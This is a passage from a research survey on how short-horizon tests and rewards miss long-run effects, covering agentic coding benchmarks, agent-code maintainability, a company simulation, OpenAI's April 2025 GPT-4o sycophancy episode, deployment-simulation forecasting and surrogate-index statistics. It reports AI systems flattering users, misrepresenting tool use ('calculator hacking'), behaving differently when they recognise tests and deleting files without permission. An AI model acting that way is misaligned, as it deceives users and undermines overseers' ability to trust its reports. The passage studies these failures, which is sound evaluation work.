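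One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the third searches by the structure of the code as well as its text. Later versions add automatic fixes and three more languages. An agent that builds Python-specific rules throughout the program can pass the first set of tests, but may then have to rewrite much of it when the second and fifth versions add languages.

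Under the strictest measure, the code must pass every test at a checkpoint, including those from earlier checkpoints. GPT 5.5 met this standard at 14.8% of checkpoints, the highest rate of the 15 models, and no model solved every checkpoint of any problem. When tests from earlier checkpoints were excluded, GPT 5.5's rate was 28.1%. Across models, the share of checkpoints where the code passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, while the average cost per checkpoint rose by a factor of 2.2.

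Later features may be harder, so the decline need not come from bad inherited code. To separate these causes, an experimenter could give some agents a clean version of the code partway through. Orlanski and colleagues avoid this because they want agents to work with the consequences of their earlier choices.

They also measure the code itself. The first measure, structural erosion, shows how far a program's complexity has collected in a few complicated functions. It gives each function f a mass:

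mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f)

Here CC, or cyclomatic complexity, is the number of independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a program has ten small functions, each with a CC of 4 and 25 lines, and one large function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines. The small functions together have the same mass as the large one, 200, so erosion is 0.5. If an agent adds the next feature inside the large function, raising its CC to 30 and its length to 144 lines, erosion rises to 0.64.

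The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Orlanski and colleagues compared both measures with the histories of 473 open-source Python projects.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
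| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

In one run, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The agent wrote a separate pair of nearly identical branches for each of seven command-line options instead of writing one shared helper.

The comparison with human projects is loose because a step is a checkpoint for the agents but a sampled commit for the projects, and the two may involve very different amounts of work. The human developers were also maintaining established software, while the agents were building new programs from scratch.

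Erosion barely predicts whether the agent succeeds at its next checkpoint. Its correlation is −0.018 with the next pass rate and 0.167 with the next checkpoint's cost. The number of lines of code predicts both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502. Tidier code did not make the agents more successful either. A prompt telling GPT 5.5 to avoid clutter and overgrown functions cut its average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but its strict solve rate fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Perhaps the agent spent effort on tidiness that it needed for correctness. In most tests, prompts like this one made the agent's early code cleaner but did not stop the later decline.

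Developers can calculate erosion as soon as the agent submits its code, so they could add a penalty for it to the reward without lengthening the rollout. But they would then be rewarding low erosion because it is supposed to lead to later success, as in Marklund and colleagues' stepping-stone example, and here that link is very weak. Eroded code may still be harder for human programmers to work with, but the benchmark doesn't test them.

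### The same next task on human and agent code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, provide the control that the checkpoint experiment lacks. Their method, CodeThread, turns an ordinary benchmark issue into two tasks:

1. Start with the human-written code that the issue concerns, and delete the bodies of the relevant functions.
2. Ask an agent to restore the missing functionality. Keep its version only if it passes the tests of existing behaviour and still fails the tests for the issue.
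3. Have the same agent fix the issue twice, once in the human code and once in the agent's version, and run the benchmark's tests on both results.

Both starting versions pass the same tests, so testing them at the end of the first task would not distinguish them. Any systematic difference in step 3 depends on something those tests did not measure.

Patel and colleagues applied the method to four models and four benchmarks. The table shows the change in the percentage of issues fixed when the agent worked on agent code instead of human code. It covers only the tasks available for all four models. The number of these tasks can be calculated from the published percentages.

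| Benchmark | Shared tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agents did worse on agent code in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The gaps on the two smallest benchmarks mean little because none exceeds two tasks. Across all 406 tasks and four models, the average drop was about 5.5 points. The drop was largest for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), at 8.2 points, and smallest for bug fixes, at about 4.

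Each agent made only one attempt per version, so some of the differences are luck. In the full data, the two attempts had different outcomes in 454 cases, and the attempt on human code succeeded in 64.3% of them. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if the two kinds of code were equally easy to work with.

However, two features of the design may exaggerate the gap. First, the issue describes a fault or a missing feature in the human code. If an agent's restored version does not have that fault, step 2 discards it, even though it would have saved a developer the second task. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the selection, but report that most tasks are kept and that the discarded successes are often incidental. Second, the tests in step 3 come from the original projects, whose developers wrote them with the human code in mind. An agent's version could fail them because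 it follows a different but reasonable convention.

Patel and colleagues analysed 405 of the cases with different outcomes to find out what makes agent code harder to build on. Differences in the complexity of the starting code did not predict which attempt would succeed. The clearest predictor in that code was a change to input checks or error handling. When the agent's version contained such a change, the odds that only the attempt on human code succeeded were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92).

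For example, the human code might raise an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version silently substitutes an empty one. If no existing test leaves the value out, both versions pass. A later feature that relies on the error then works only on the human code. But such changes explain a limited part of the gap. A language model that examined the failures linked the change directly to the failing test in only 20.6% of the cases it judged.

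The difference in error handling already exists at the end of the first task, so a test that omits the value would reveal it without a longer rollout. But whoever writes that test has to guess that this behaviour will matter. A function can have many behaviours that its specification doesn't cover, and a longer rollout shows which of them matter, though only for the follow-on tasks it includes.

Follow-on success is also a noisy reward. With success rates near 50%, a developer would need about 660 independent follow-on attempts on each version for a gap of 5.5 percentage points to equal two standard errors. Asking maintainers to review the two starting versions might be cheaper. If they consistently refused the versions that later caused failures, their reviews could replace the follow-on task. In METR's study, nobody extended the changes that maintainers judged, and Patel and colleagues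 extended code without maintainer review, so neither study can test whether reviews predict later failures.

Patel and colleagues suspect that the harm would compound over chains of more than two tasks, but they did not test any. Agents also did all the follow-on work, so the results do not show how much harder agent code is for human programmers to extend.

### A company run for 50 days instead of 500

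Agents also fail when the score covers the whole period they have to plan for. In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), agents run a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. They set prices, buy advertising, fund development and negotiate with business customers. The score is the company's cash at the end, and the run stops early if the company goes bankrupt. Many costs are immediate, while the resulting revenue or improvement in reputation can take weeks.

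Only three of the 16 models finished above $1 million in any of their three runs. In their best runs, Claude Fable 5 reached $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 $2.4 million. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in its other two runs. A simple program with fixed prices and no language model made $15.8 million after the researchers tuned it by trying many settings.

Chen and colleagues then shortened the simulation to 50 days and told the agents to maximise cash over that period. No model they evaluated finished above its starting balance. The agents knew when the run would end, and nothing after that date affected the score, so a mismatch between the scored period and the goal cannot explain these results. Chen and colleagues conclude that most current models are weak at coordinating decisions even toward a short-term goal.

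The other experiments also point to difficulties besides length. Removing the simulated competitor made the 500-day task much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the first four weeks, three of the weakest models were far less accurate than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at predicting their cash a month ahead.

The 50-day result is hard to interpret on its own because a new company has to pay for advertising and development before subscriptions can cover those costs. Fifty days may be too short for almost any strategy to make a profit, and an agent that spent very little would presumably finish just below its starting balance. Chen and colleagues compare the short runs with the starting balance rather than with their rule-based program, so it is unclear how much money a competent manager could have made.

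Even the 500-day score counts only the cash each company had collected by day 500, not what its remaining customers would pay afterward. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420, while Claude Fable 5 still had subscribers in the final week. On day 469, Claude Fable 5 wrote a forecast in which weekly spending on operations fell from $35,000 to $7,000 by the last week. Like the hopper's dive, that plan can make sense if nothing after the limit counts.

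## Evidence from deployed assistants and coding tools

Records from deployed systems cover people who rely on AI for their own purposes over weeks or months. These records are harder to interpret than experiments because companies usually change several things at once and users decide how much to rely on AI. A bad outcome can therefore have many causes besides a short training horizon.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

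On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

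The new model generally did well in the offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts, and in the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users in the test had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

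By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model's behavior. It changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

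The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it used some of the same feedback. OpenAI's A/B tests compare thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If training makes a model better at getting a thumbs-up, the model will tend to score higher on a test that counts thumbs-ups, whether or not it helps people more. Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbots had the same advantage when customers rated them before learning what they had bought.

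OpenAI's account of its own mistake is good evidence of what the company did, because it knows which signals it added and had little reason to invent the embarrassing detail that it had overridden its testers. Willison (2025) found OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem of an outage.

The evidence about causes is weaker. OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI could have tested this by training the same update without the thumbs signal and comparing the two models, but neither account reports such a comparison.

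It is also unclear how much the timing of the feedback mattered. The second account puts more weight on the balance between reward signals. Much of the flattery was visible in individual responses, so raters told to penalise it could have caught it immediately. Delayed feedback would matter more for measuring what happened after users acted on impulses the model had encouraged, or became emotionally dependent on the model. OpenAI published no measurements of those outcomes.

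OpenAI said it would change how it uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It would have to wait to measure that satisfaction or predict it statistically from earlier behaviour. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process and to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B results look good. In 2026, it reported a new way to test models before release that uses real conversations.

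### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) summarises the method, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the details. It has four steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
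2. Have the unreleased model write the next response.
3. Use a language model to label the responses for known kinds of misbehaviour, and search them for new kinds. The share of responses with each label is the forecast.
4. After release, label real responses from the new model in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about tool use. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 responses, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times larger.

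Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and with the assumption that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one. A large change here means that the actual rate of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

| Comparison | Simulation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Correct direction, 13 large changes | 12 | 7 (difficult prompts) |
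| Correct direction, all 27 changes | 20 | 16 (difficult prompts) |
| Closer forecast for GPT-5.4, 11 large changes | 8 | 3 (previous rate) |
| Closer forecast for GPT-5.4, all 20 categories | 11 | 9 (previous rate) |

The test with difficult prompts got six large changes wrong. Three of them were in one category, extremism, where the test found no violations by any of the models and so predicted no change. The simulation had more trouble beating the assumption that rates would stay the same. On the overall score that the researchers had chosen in advance, it did no better than that assumption (p = 0.66).

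Williams and colleagues registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release in March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, when the model was already in use but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. OpenAI's summary describes the forecasts as preregistered, which simplifies this history.

The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real services. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The simulation could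 still find a new problem, since the automated search would have detected calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it.

Using real conversations also makes a test harder for a model to recognise, which reduces the risk that it behaves better only because it recognises the test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of traditional evaluations.

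However, the simulation replaces only one response in a conversation that took place with the older model. If a new model is more flattering, users may confide in it more or ask for different advice, and its later responses will then depend on conversations that aren't in the old records. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns. But the check after release also labels one response at a time, so the method could predict these labels perfectly without measuring what users do with the advice.

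Emotional reliance is the tracked category closest to the harms of the GPT-4o update. The simulation predicted 10.6 cases per 100,000 responses, below the previous model's rate of 12.6, but the actual rate was 32.1. The missing turns may have contributed to this gap, although errors in the simulated service could also explain it. Sycophancy was not one of the 20 categories. A grader for it could have detected much of the flattery in GPT-4o's individual responses, but the study did not test that model.

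Some failures are too rare or too new to appear in the sample. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The ChatGPT sample also excluded enterprise customers and conversations with attached files. Old conversations may not show how people will use a new feature.

Coding agents are harder to replay because a single turn can involve hundreds of actions, such as editing files or contacting other services. Letting an unreleased agent take these actions on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so in these tests a second language model simulates the response to each action. This model has access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

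Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees' coding agents, using records from GPT-5.4 to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company. Another model was shown a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. With all these sources of information, it wrongly chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the 50% that guessing would produce, compared with 11.6% without them. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4, the simulated rates of misbehaviour were close to those in real use.

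The agentic version covers many more actions than a chat response, but it still stops at the end of the agent's turn. It can measure how often an agent deletes a file without permission, but not how much work the team later loses because the file is gone. Measuring that loss requires data from after the agent has finished.

### Twice as many code changes at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. The records contain 196,212 pull requests.

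Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, and adjusted for changes among coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

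The share of pull requests that the company merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, rose by a factor of 1.4 per developer, but all pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8, so the share that were reverts fell slightly.

The low number of reverts is evidence against a large deferred harm that would have appeared during the study. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. If AI-authored changes were twice as likely as others to need reverting, and developers reverted them promptly, the share of changes reverted would have risen by a factor of about 1.9. The researchers also looked for later bug fixes by the same author in the same project. AI-authored changes preceded more fixes than other changes did, but they also preceded more new features. The two increases differed by only 0.3 percentage points after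 7 days and 0.6 after 14, and neither difference was statistically significant.

This evidence is weaker for harm that takes longer to appear. The company's total volume of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, or roughly 9% a month if growth was steady. If developers took six months to revert a bad change, the reverts in April 2026 would be of changes from October 2025, when volume was much smaller. The share of reverts in April would then be about 40% lower than if developers had reverted the same proportion of changes immediately. Much of the AI-authored code was also new, because its share rose fastest after November 2025.

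If a change works but makes the program harder to extend, developers will probably build on it or rewrite it later rather than revert it. Patel and colleagues found this kind of problem when they gave agents a second task on agent-written code. At the company, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, faster than pull requests as a whole. Without data from the issue tracker, He and colleagues could not tell whether developers were repairing new AI-written code or fixing a backlog of old faults.

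The merge rate is hard to interpret because the review process changed during the study. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. METR's maintainers, by contrast, read each change closely and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. Less thorough review could let more faults through and delay their discovery, which would also make an early count of reverts less informative.

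Other organisations also have lower review rates. In data from 224 organisations, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that people review AI pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, so it may come mainly from a few people who submit many changes.

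He et al. call merges, reverts and early fixes "short-horizon proxies" that miss defects, incidents and maintainability. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they cannot rule out longer-term harm. Estimating the longer-term effect would require tracking each month's code for the same length of time and counting both reverts and the hours people spent repairing the code.

### More code, but little more use

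*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined later stages between writing code and using it, in a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

Developers who used autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents made about 180% more commits and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases.

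The major app stores also received more new apps. Monthly releases on Apple's store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 in 2023 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on Apple's store, Google's store or the Chrome extension store. The study used ratings to measure use on Apple's store because it could not observe downloads there. The share of new apps on that store with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

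Training incentives could contribute to this gap, since agents trained to finish tasks quickly might write code that people have to repair before releasing it. But the gap could appear even if the code were perfect, because people still have to decide what to build, review the code and prepare the release.

Demirer and colleagues describe this with a chain of production stages. Suppose a tool multiplies the input to one stage by A, while human effort at that stage stays the same. Their fitted model then multiplies the stage's output by

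(0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3).

The formula gives the input a weight of 0.75 and human effort a weight of 0.25. The exponents reflect an estimate that extra code substitutes poorly for that effort. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%. The table applies the formula repeatedly, starting with the measured effect of autocomplete on lines of code. It also shows the measured effects of interactive agents.

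| Increase in | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | Interactive agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 228% (input) | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% |

Autocomplete only suggests code as a developer types, and the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. Its gains still shrink on the way to a release, even though it doesn't carry out whole tasks that it could finish carelessly. This makes human bottlenecks a plausible explanation for much of the pattern with agents too. The model's fit to the autocomplete results is weaker evidence for the model, since Demirer and colleagues chose its two parameters to match those results and describe the model as highly stylised.

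Use of new apps may have stayed flat for other reasons. People have limited time for apps, so doubling the supply need not increase total use. Easier programming may also lead developers to build apps that few people want. And three months may be too short for users to discover a good app or for its developer to improve it, in which case the study's cut-off would miss some of the benefit.

Demirer and colleagues could infer quality only from ratings and downloads, and their data do not cover software that companies build for internal use. To distinguish bottlenecks from deferred harm, researchers would need to know how developers spent their time before each release. If finished code mostly waited for review, adding reviewers should increase releases. If developers mostly spent the time repairing agents' earlier work, more reviewers would help less, and penalising agents in training for work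 that later needs repair could help more.

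## Predicting long-run effects from short product experiments

Online services had to judge product changes from short tests long before they offered AI assistants. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users a new version of its product (the treatment) and others the current version (the control), then compares the two groups. The company usually wants to know whether the new version will keep people using the service months later, but it has to decide within days or weeks. Statisticians have developed ways to predict long-run effects from early data, and a few companies have checked such predictions against longer tests.

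### What changes after the first two weeks

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what companies have learned about predicting long-run effects from short product experiments. The organisers drafted a list of claims, which 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities discussed at a one-day workshop and then helped revise. Tests typically last between three days and three months, and an earlier survey of 13 organisations found that most run for two weeks or less. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 tests a year.

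Early results can be too high because of novelty effects, in which people respond to a change partly because it is new. When Pinterest tested badges, daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. User learning can make early results too low, because people take time to adjust their habits. For example, people who keep seeing poor adverts gradually learn to ignore all adverts. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of adverts could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

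Workshop participants estimated that a change to how a social media platform ranks content takes about a month to have half its eventual effect on daily users. If the remaining effect halves every month, a one-week test shows 15% of the total and a two-week test shows 28%. A company could correct for this with a fixed multiplier if the effects of every change followed the same curve, but the effect of the badges followed nearly the opposite curve.

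### Prentice's criterion

Medical researchers have a similar problem. A cancer trial may measure tumour size because waiting to compare survival would take years. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict condition for calling such a measurement a surrogate: a test for a treatment effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. In practice, this requires that once researchers know a patient's surrogate history, knowing which treatment the patient received does not improve their prediction of the outcome. With Y for the outcome, S for the surrogate and W for the treatment,

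P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S).

Tumour size can predict survival well and still fail this condition. If a drug shrinks tumours but damages the heart, treated patients will die sooner than untreated patients whose tumours are the same size.

The condition can also fail when the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (Kallus and Mao, 2020) shows that this happens if something unmeasured influences both the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose people with more free time watch more videos and keep their subscriptions longer, and a new feature makes everyone watch more. Among users who watch five hours a week, those with the feature then have less free time on average than those without it, so they cancel more often. Treatment therefore predicts cancellation even among people with the same viewing time.

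Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) add that Prentice's criteria are hard to verify and that the practical condition matches his definition only when each endpoint has only two possible values, such as alive or dead.

### The surrogate index, step by step

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-run measurements into one prediction. Their method uses a new experiment, which records each person's treatment and short-run measurements, and a set of past records, which contain the same measurements and the long-run outcome. The past records don't need to show who received the treatment. The method has three steps:

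1. In the past records, fit a model that predicts the long-run outcome from the short-run measurements and from characteristics people had beforehand.
2. Use the model to predict the outcome for everyone in both arms of the new experiment.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's.

The predicted outcome is the surrogate index. It plays the same part as the learned value in bootstrapping.

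The estimate is correct under three assumptions. The first is that assignment to treatment is as good as random, which an A/B test ensures. The second, surrogacy, is that Prentice's condition holds for the short-run measurements taken together. The third, comparability, is that the measurements have the same relationship to the long-run outcome in the past records as in the new experiment. Researchers cannot test surrogacy with these two data sets, because neither contains both a person's treatment and their long-run outcome.

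In an example with invented numbers, a video service wants to know how many new customers will still subscribe after six months. Its past records give the model

chance of staying = 0.40 + 0.03 × active days + 0.02 × titles finished,

where both measurements cover the first two weeks. The service tests better recommendations and, separately, daily reminders to open the app.

| Version | Active days | Titles finished | Predicted to stay | Actually stay |
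|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 6.0 | 4.0 | 66% | 66% |
| Better recommendations | 6.5 | 4.5 | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| Daily reminders | 7.0 | 4.0 | 69% | 64% |

The predicted gain of 2.5 points for the recommendations is the extra half day times 0.03 plus the extra half title times 0.02. The prediction is right because customers are active more often for the usual reason, which is that they have found more to watch.

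The reminders add a full active day because people open the app to clear them. These visits don't make the subscription more valuable, so by themselves they would leave 66% of customers subscribed, not the predicted 69%. The reminders also annoy people, which neither measurement captures, and this annoyance lowers the subscription rate by two points. The index therefore predicts a gain of three points when the actual effect is a loss of two. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which the treatment moves the surrogate and the long-run outcome in opposite directions. A company that launched the version with the best index would choose the reminders and end up with a subscription rate 4.5 points lower than with the recommendations.

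Testing the reminders on more people would make the estimate more precise without correcting its bias. Recording how many people switch the reminders off could help, but only if past records include enough similar cases to estimate how switching them off relates to later cancellation.

Athey and colleagues checked their method on a job-training experiment in California that had followed participants at four sites for nine years. They hid the long-run results for one site, Riverside, and hid the treatment assignments at the other three, which served as past records. Six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments were enough to estimate the nine-year effect on average employment at Riverside, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the direct measurement. All four sites ran the same programme in the same state, so comparability was more likely to hold. They propose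 a library of indices for different types of programme, each checked in this way.

Results are less favourable across more varied programmes. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, compared the method's estimates with the results of nine long-run trials in development economics. The surrogate estimates were more precise but too low on average. The standard error does not include this bias, because the usual calculation assumes that surrogacy and comparability hold.

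### What 200 Netflix tests found

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) report the best-known check of the surrogate index on a commercial service in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. They used 1,098 test arms, each a different version of Netflix's personalisation algorithms, from tests that ran for at least 63 days. The long-run outcome was the average of a daily measurement over those 63 days. The index predicted this average from the first 14 days of the same measurement, which they call an auto-surrogate. They fitted the model either to the same users' behaviour before the test or to data from a similar test.

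The index and the full 63 days of data led to the same statistical conclusion for about 95% of arms. Much of this agreement was easy to achieve, because about 79% of arms had no statistically significant effect over 63 days, and a rule that always reported no effect would have matched the long test on all of those. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The index found no significant effect in about 86.5% of arms, so the two methods must have disagreed on at least 7.5% of them and agreed on at most 92.5%.

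Precision and recall are more informative, because they concern the arms that Netflix might have launched. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the company would launch any arm with a significantly positive effect. Under that rule, the 63-day data would have supported 79% of the launches based on the index (precision), and the index would have identified 65% of the launches supported by the 63-day data (recall). For every 100 launches based on the 63-day data, the index would therefore have led to about 82, of which 65 were the same. None of the arms launched on the basis of the index would have had a significantly negative effect over 63 days.

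Zhang and colleagues argue that a 14-day test is probably the better choice even though it misses a third of the good changes. A company would need to run about 53% more tests to make up for the missed gains, while shorter tests could allow up to four times as many. This assumes that extra tests cost almost nothing, that the additional ideas are as good as the existing ones and that the gains add up.

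The comparison overstates how well the index would predict a distant outcome, for three reasons. First, the 14 days that the index uses make up 22% of the 63-day average. If a change raises the daily measurement by 1 for two weeks, it must then lower the measurement by more than 0.29 a day over the next seven weeks for the 63-day average effect to be negative. Second, both estimates come from the same users. If one arm happens to get slightly keener viewers, both of its results will be higher, and the estimates will agree for a reason unrelated to the product. Third, a loss that begins after day 63 would not appear in either estimate.

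### When early and late effects have opposite signs

Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement that the early and late effects of a change usually have the same sign. Besides the Netflix results, they cite a Microsoft team that could not find an experiment in which a significant effect had later become significant in the opposite direction. Participants also thought that published research exaggerates how often reversals happen, because reversals are more interesting. They identified areas where reversals are more common, including content quality, pricing and games that charge players heavily.

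| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
| Facebook ranked posts for some users with fewer penalties for clickbait and similar content | After a month, impressions were about 0.4% higher | After two years, overall activity was lower |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was 0.5% lower | After three months, watch time was higher than in the comparison group |
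| Bing made its search results less relevant | People put more effort into refining their searches | People came back less often |

In all four cases, lower quality produced more activity at first and less later. This pattern is a concern for an assistant that people rate or keep talking to, since flattery and unnecessary follow-up questions can also add activity. Sigerson and colleagues think a similar prediction problem may arise for chatbots when a company changes the language model or its system prompt, though their main examples come from services such as search, social media and video.

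The claim that reversals are rare is expert judgement supported by limited data. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies tend to stop tests early when the effects are very large, whether good or bad, and to reserve long tests for their most important changes. They therefore seldom run a test long enough to detect a change that looks bad after a week but would pay off after a year.

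Participants found it hard to improve on the auto-surrogate, which uses the early effect on the metric the company ultimately cares about. But they mostly judged surrogates by whether they led to the same decision as a long test, which is easier than predicting the size of the effect. The auto-surrogate also works poorly for rare events, such as booking a holiday, and for new products. Participants were sceptical of complicated indices because managers want to know why an index moved before they act on it.

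Participants also preferred surrogates learned from past experiments to ones learned from ordinary user records. In user records, people who are active this week tend to be active next year partly because they have more free time, so a model can overstate what a product gains by making someone more active. In a 21-month experiment at Pandora, estimates from observational data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, even with elaborate statistical corrections. But a surrogate learned only from experiments needs at least as many long-term experiments as it has components, and few companies have run enough relevant ones. Participants concluded that nothing can replace a good long-term experiment, and that even a few such experiments are valuable for checking a surrogate.

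### Using past experiments to predict new ones

In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) first tested the assumptions behind the surrogate index on an unusually large collection of 196 long experiments from the delivery company DoorDash. If surrogacy and comparability both held and the relationships were linear, the same equation should link early to late values for both the control group's averages and the treatment effects. The data were clearly inconsistent with this (p = 0.000023), so at least one of the assumptions failed.

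Hartog and colleagues' alternative treats each past experiment as one data point. To predict a new change's effect on day 55, they take its daily effects from days 6 to 19, find past experiments whose effects followed a similar path, and fit a regression that predicts the day-55 effect from the early ones. Because the regression predicts the effect directly, rather than each group's outcome, it does not require treated and untreated users to follow the same equation. They tested the method by repeatedly predicting the effects in the next 50 experiments from earlier ones. It was more accurate than two methods that predict each group's average outcome, but they could not compare it with the original surrogate index, which needs data on individual users.

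Their theory assumes that each experiment is large enough for chance differences between its groups to be negligible. Sigerson and colleagues warn that these differences can matter. If researchers randomly reshuffle which users count as treated, no experiment has a true effect, yet the apparent early and late effects will still be strongly related because they come from the same people. One solution is to split each experiment's users at random and use one half to measure the early effect and the other half the late one.

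Permanent changes are also harder to evaluate because they continue to affect people after the test ends. A new recommendation algorithm or an updated assistant can annoy users in month three in ways that nothing in the first two weeks revealed, a possibility the surrogacy assumption rules out. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) therefore lets the prediction depend on whether a person is still receiving the treatment, as well as on their early behaviour. In two experiments on the messaging service WeChat, each with more than a million users, this method worked better than existing ones.

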